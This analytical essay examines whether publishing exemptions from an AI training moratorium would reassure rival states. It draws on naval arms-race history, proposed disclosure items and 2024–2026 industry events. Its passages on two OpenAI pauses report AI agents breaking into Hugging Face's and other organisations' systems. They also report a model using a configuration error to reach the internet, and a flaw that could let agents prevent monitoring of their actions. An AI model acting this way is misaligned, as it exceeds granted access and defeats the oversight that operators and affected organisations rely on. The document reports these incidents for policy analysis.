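A government may need privacy to explain these pressures to a rival. In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about missile defences. In the letter, which Perkovich reproduces, he said that Congress and public opinion were pressing him to deploy them and to build more offensive weapons. He expected that if he gave in, Kosygin would face the same pressure. Johnson could hardly have said in public that he wanted a rival's help in resisting his own voters. The letter began the process that led to limits on both kinds of weapon in 1972.

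Perkovich thinks domestic politics is now one of the main obstacles to arms control, because leaders expect to lose more at home by compromising than they would gain. Publishing exemptions will help State A's voters enforce a halt if they want one, but it will give them a reason to demand more exemptions if they mainly want to win the race.

### What to publish about a training run

These cases are a weak basis for predictions about AI. They show how a disclosure can go wrong better than how often it will, because there are only a handful and historians know them well because most ended in a crisis or a treaty. Some confidential exchanges may have worked, with their records still secret. The cases also concern things that governments can count. Germany took three years to build a single dreadnought, whereas a thief can copy a trained model in hours.

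At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their models. They exempted information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but said that they should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) is the most detailed discussion of what AI developers should disclose before a large training run. It goes through what a company could reveal and weighs the objections to each item. The table adds what a rival state could learn from five of these items.

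| Item | What State B could learn | Objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | How long it has to respond | Competitors may rush to release first |
| Number of operations | The rough size of the run | Reveals likely performance and costs |
| Training data | What the model may be good at | Gives away an advantage over competitors |
| Location and power of the cluster | Which building to watch | May help attackers and reveals costs |
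| Security measures | How hard the model would be to steal | Shows attackers where to look for weaknesses |

Belfield says that companies and governments must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of publishing several items, including dates and operations. He is firmer about security, saying that a company should state publicly only that its protection meets its commitments and give the details to its home government. He is less worried about revealing the location of the largest clusters, because a site that uses a gigawatt of power is hard to hide and too big to be economical for much besides frontier training.

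Under this proposal, a company would give confidential details to its own government, and State B would receive only the public part. When Belfield writes that governments want reassurance that no secret or dangerous runs are taking place, he means runs in their own countries. To reassure State B, State A would have to share some of the confidential details with it, as the United States and Russia did with details of their missiles. Developer X might object more strongly to that than to telling its own government.

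Belfield also suggests checking the items against each other. The dates, number of operations, amount of data and expected capability should be roughly consistent, and a mismatch would justify further questions. The British experience with Krupp shows the risk of checking only some of the figures. The Admiralty compared shipyards with gun factories and found that they matched, but the delays were in the armour.

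The register would also need to define when a run begins. In 1909 British ministers argued about orders, stocks of material and keels, any of which could count as starting a ship early. Developer X will probably do small test runs before 1 March, and it may keep improving the finished model after 29 May. If the entry doesn't mention this work and State B finds out, State B may decide the whole entry was false. State A could reduce this risk by also listing the preparations and later work, but that would reveal more about its methods.

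State B might believe the whole disclosure and still prepare for a larger training run. In 1909 a Foreign Office clerk wrote that what the Germans could do if they needed to mattered more than what they said they had done or intended to do. If State A has 500,000 chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could carry out about 1.6×10²⁷ operations in 90 days, three times what Developer X is permitted. Only a limit on the chips themselves, or inspectors who can see what the chips are being used for, would address that fear.

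## What AI developers and governments did when progress or pauses became public

No government has published an exemption from an AI moratorium, so the nearest evidence within AI comes from other announcements. Developers have released or described models that put them level with or ahead of their rivals. Since August 2026, some have also announced that they had stopped part of their training.

Competitors can use a newly launched model, test it and sometimes copy its methods, whereas a register entry like Developer X's would give them only a size, a purpose and some dates. But no launch so far has come with official permission to do something forbidden to everyone else, and that permission might provoke rivals more than the model itself does.

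### DeepSeek's report and DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a technical report on its V3 model in late December 2024. The report contained most of the information a register would, but only after the run had finished. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.79 million chip-hours in total and trained the model on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment, so at six operations per parameter the run took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. Specialists were impressed, but the stock market barely reacted.

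On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that anyone could download. A week later its app was the most popular free one in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors were worried partly about the low cost of training DeepSeek's models, which the company had published a month earlier. A chatbot that people could try affected them much more than the published figures had. This is better evidence about investors than about State B, though, since intelligence agencies read technical reports.

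OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive on the day of the crash and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but the date isn't evidence of a reaction, because Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks. OpenAI had also hidden most of its models' reasoning from users, while R1 displayed its own. On 31 January Altman said that OpenAI would show more, and he credited R1 for the change. In China, the head of Baidu had long argued against giving models away, but in February the company announced that it would give away its next one.

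Most of that winter's spending plans predated the panic over R1. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data centres on 3 January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion, the day after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have been the reason. Meta said on 24 January that it would spend at least $60 billion that year. The companies could have cut their budgets after the crash if R1 had convinced them that they needed fewer chips, but they kept spending.

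President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In April his administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. But officials had been discussing that step since the Biden administration, and the Trump administration allowed the sales again within months.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. Thirteen days later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to his staff, according to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. He moved people onto improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, health and shopping. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

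OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 is probably the clearest case of a visible lead spurring a follower, because OpenAI's chief executive reportedly sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to respond. The release of GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence than the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the model had been in the works for months and that the code red had helped but didn't explain its release date. The known changes were to a product and to who worked on it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI started a larger training run because of Gemini 3, and a company could still reassign its staff in this way under a moratorium.

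Altman told CNBC on the day of the GPT-5.2 launch that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than he had feared. He could learn this within weeks because his engineers could test Google's model and he could see whether customers were leaving. State B would find it harder to correct an exaggerated fear of Developer X's run, because it would have no model to test before the end of May, and perhaps none afterwards if State A kept the model for research.

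### A model that rivals could not test

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Competitors could read Anthropic's claims but mostly couldn't check them.

A week later, OpenAI offered vetted security specialists a version of its GPT-5.4 model with fewer restrictions on cyber work. It had begun giving such specialists expanded access in February, so Mythos may have influenced the timing without being the reason for the programme. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. The natural response for the banks was to fix their software. State B might likewise respond to Developer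 X's entry by strengthening its defences, which would neither show that it felt reassured nor speed up the race.

A Chinese response is much harder to identify. Chinese developers were already releasing new models every few months, and Beijing was already paying for a domestic chip industry because of American export controls. More model releases or chip spending after April would not show that Mythos was the cause. If China had started a secret project in response, outsiders probably would not know.

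In all three cases the companies were already racing without a moratorium. OpenAI would have trained stronger models in 2025 and 2026 whatever its rivals announced, so an announcement could at most change the order or timing of its work. A state keeping to a moratorium would have much more room to accelerate, so these cases may understate the effect that news of a rival's lead could have on it.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

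In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it based on the results. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

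OpenAI's pause left out much of what a moratorium would cover. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold but continued smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI said the security work caused significant costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

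A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed systems, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

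OpenAI disclosed the start of this pause much more promptly than its end. It stopped training on about 20 September and had said so by 25 September, but it did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows. A competitor that stopped on 25 September and waited for that announcement would have paused for 28 days in response to a pause of 11. OpenAI would already have been training for the last 22 of those days.

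Companies have more reason to promptly announce the start of a pause than its end, because pausing makes them look responsible. A register that recorded the end of each pause would help, as would a rule requiring companies to announce in advance when they will restart.

Under the theory of costly signals, the sacrifices OpenAI made by pausing don't offer rivals much reassurance either. A developer determined to win the race would also want to stop its agents from escaping, so it would have made the same sacrifices. In the drug industry, companies with little information about a rival's suspended project became less likely to suspend their own. A competitor that trusted its own security could similarly have seen OpenAI's pause as a chance to catch up.

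OpenAI did let outsiders examine some of its controls. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI itself supplied the figures for how long both pauses lasted.

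### Who slowed down

On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses. It had halted cyber evaluations run by outside groups, and for several weeks it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks. The description came soon after OpenAI's announcement, but Anthropic had its own reason to pause. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies took similar precautions after the same kind of accident, and they might have done so without hearing about each other.

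On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators to work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

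Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

Altman matched the part of the proposal that a company can carry out alone without slowing down. Embedded evaluators could still help companies hold each other to an agreed pace by making progress harder to hide, but the companies had not agreed on one. METR and Redwood had carried out their pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026, so Altman's promise may have extended access that the company was already starting to give.

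Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model because of safety and security concerns. A company can consistently delay one model when it finds a problem and still refuse to wait for everyone else. But such a delay does little to reassure rivals, because it ends when the company decides its model is ready.

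President Trump said more bluntly on 26 September, the day after OpenAI's second pause became public, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The remark accompanied the summit covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI.) He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said people had to watch it and be careful.

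Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause but before the public knew of it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, after the pause became public. A launch is a poor guide to what a company is doing that week, since the company has usually done most of the model's training well before. To find out whether Google slowed down in response to OpenAI, an outsider would need to see how Google used its chips in late September, which neither its launches nor a register would show.

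The strongest sign of restraint by a competitor came by early December, when Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. It is hard to credit OpenAI's example for this, because Anthropic had been calling for a slower pace since September and had stopped some of its work before that. OpenAI had also resumed training by then, so Anthropic was not simply pausing alongside a rival that had stopped.

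Overall, rivals matched a promise more readily than a pause. This could be because each company feared losing ground, or because most of them thought OpenAI's security problems were its own business. A voluntary pause of 11 days is a weak test, because few competitors could have changed their plans in that time and OpenAI had not asked them to.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

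The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

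The incident channel could provide a narrow kind of reassurance. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power station, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that this wasn't a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. But a message after an accident doesn't give advance notice of a training run. State B would learn that something had gone wrong at Developer X, but still might not know that the run had been planned.

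Even the channel was short of details. An October commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed what the November talks needed to settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to report.

Negotiators designing a register of exemptions would face much the same list. The commentary also argued that without reports there would be no record of past cases from which to learn how the risks develop. According to the account, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short in September, which may explain why so much was left for November.

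Bessent had a more modest agenda, expecting the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Each government could then learn something about how the other's developers assess danger, without learning which models they were training.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.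 A spoken promise with no text or monitoring gives a rival even less information than a list of exemptions would.

The two governments' announcements in September and at Shenzhen don't commit either of them to tell the other about a training run, publicly or in confidence. They had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese newspaper site UDN, and neither appears to have published an agreement on training from it by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told AFP in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

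The United States and China kept competing during their talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The rules cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China objected. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The day after meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that the two countries could develop safeguards together, but he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Global Times published the remark in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), so Chinese officials almost certainly saw it.

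In the models of AI races, that sentence amounts to a claim that the race is highly decisive. A Chinese official who took it literally would have good reason to distrust an American entry marked "safety research", since the president had said that the winner takes everything. Trump may have meant it only as a boast. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, which fits the idea that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. If Chan is right, evidence of a strong Chinese training run might make Washington less willing to talk.

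### Secrecy in a simulated race

Governments have little real experience of AI agreements, so researchers have also studied them through role-play. In a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, and each tries to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The lessons are the judgement of the three senior facilitators, who were interviewed by an expert in eliciting opinions, and not measurements of how often players did each thing.

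The facilitators remember much secrecy and spying. Theft of finished models or secret training methods was one of the most common events in the games. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it lower priority in private. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, usually because governments made them, but even then they struggled to trust each other and deception was common. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. Sometimes the losing side used military force to stop the other from deploying it.

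If real governments behaved like these players, it would be hard to reassure anyone with a register. State B would expect "safety research" to be partly a label for officials' benefit, and would expect undeclared work too. It might also steal the finished model instead of training its own, so State A has to fear theft as well as a covert run.

The games may exaggerate these reactions. Their designers set out to portray a race, and players can lie and steal in an afternoon's exercise without risking a war or their careers. But the teams knew that the game was about advanced AI and its dangers, which might have made some of them more cautious than real officials would be. The facilitators thought that good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, and that an agreement protecting each side's autonomy was critical. If such an agreement led a rival to expect that it would survive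 coming second, it would have less to fear from a published exemption.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not compare games that had a public register with games that did not, so their observations can't show whether publication would have reduced the deception or made it worse. Facilitators could test this fairly easily by giving one team in every game the same exemption, announcing it to all the players in half of the games, and counting how many of the other teams started training in secret.
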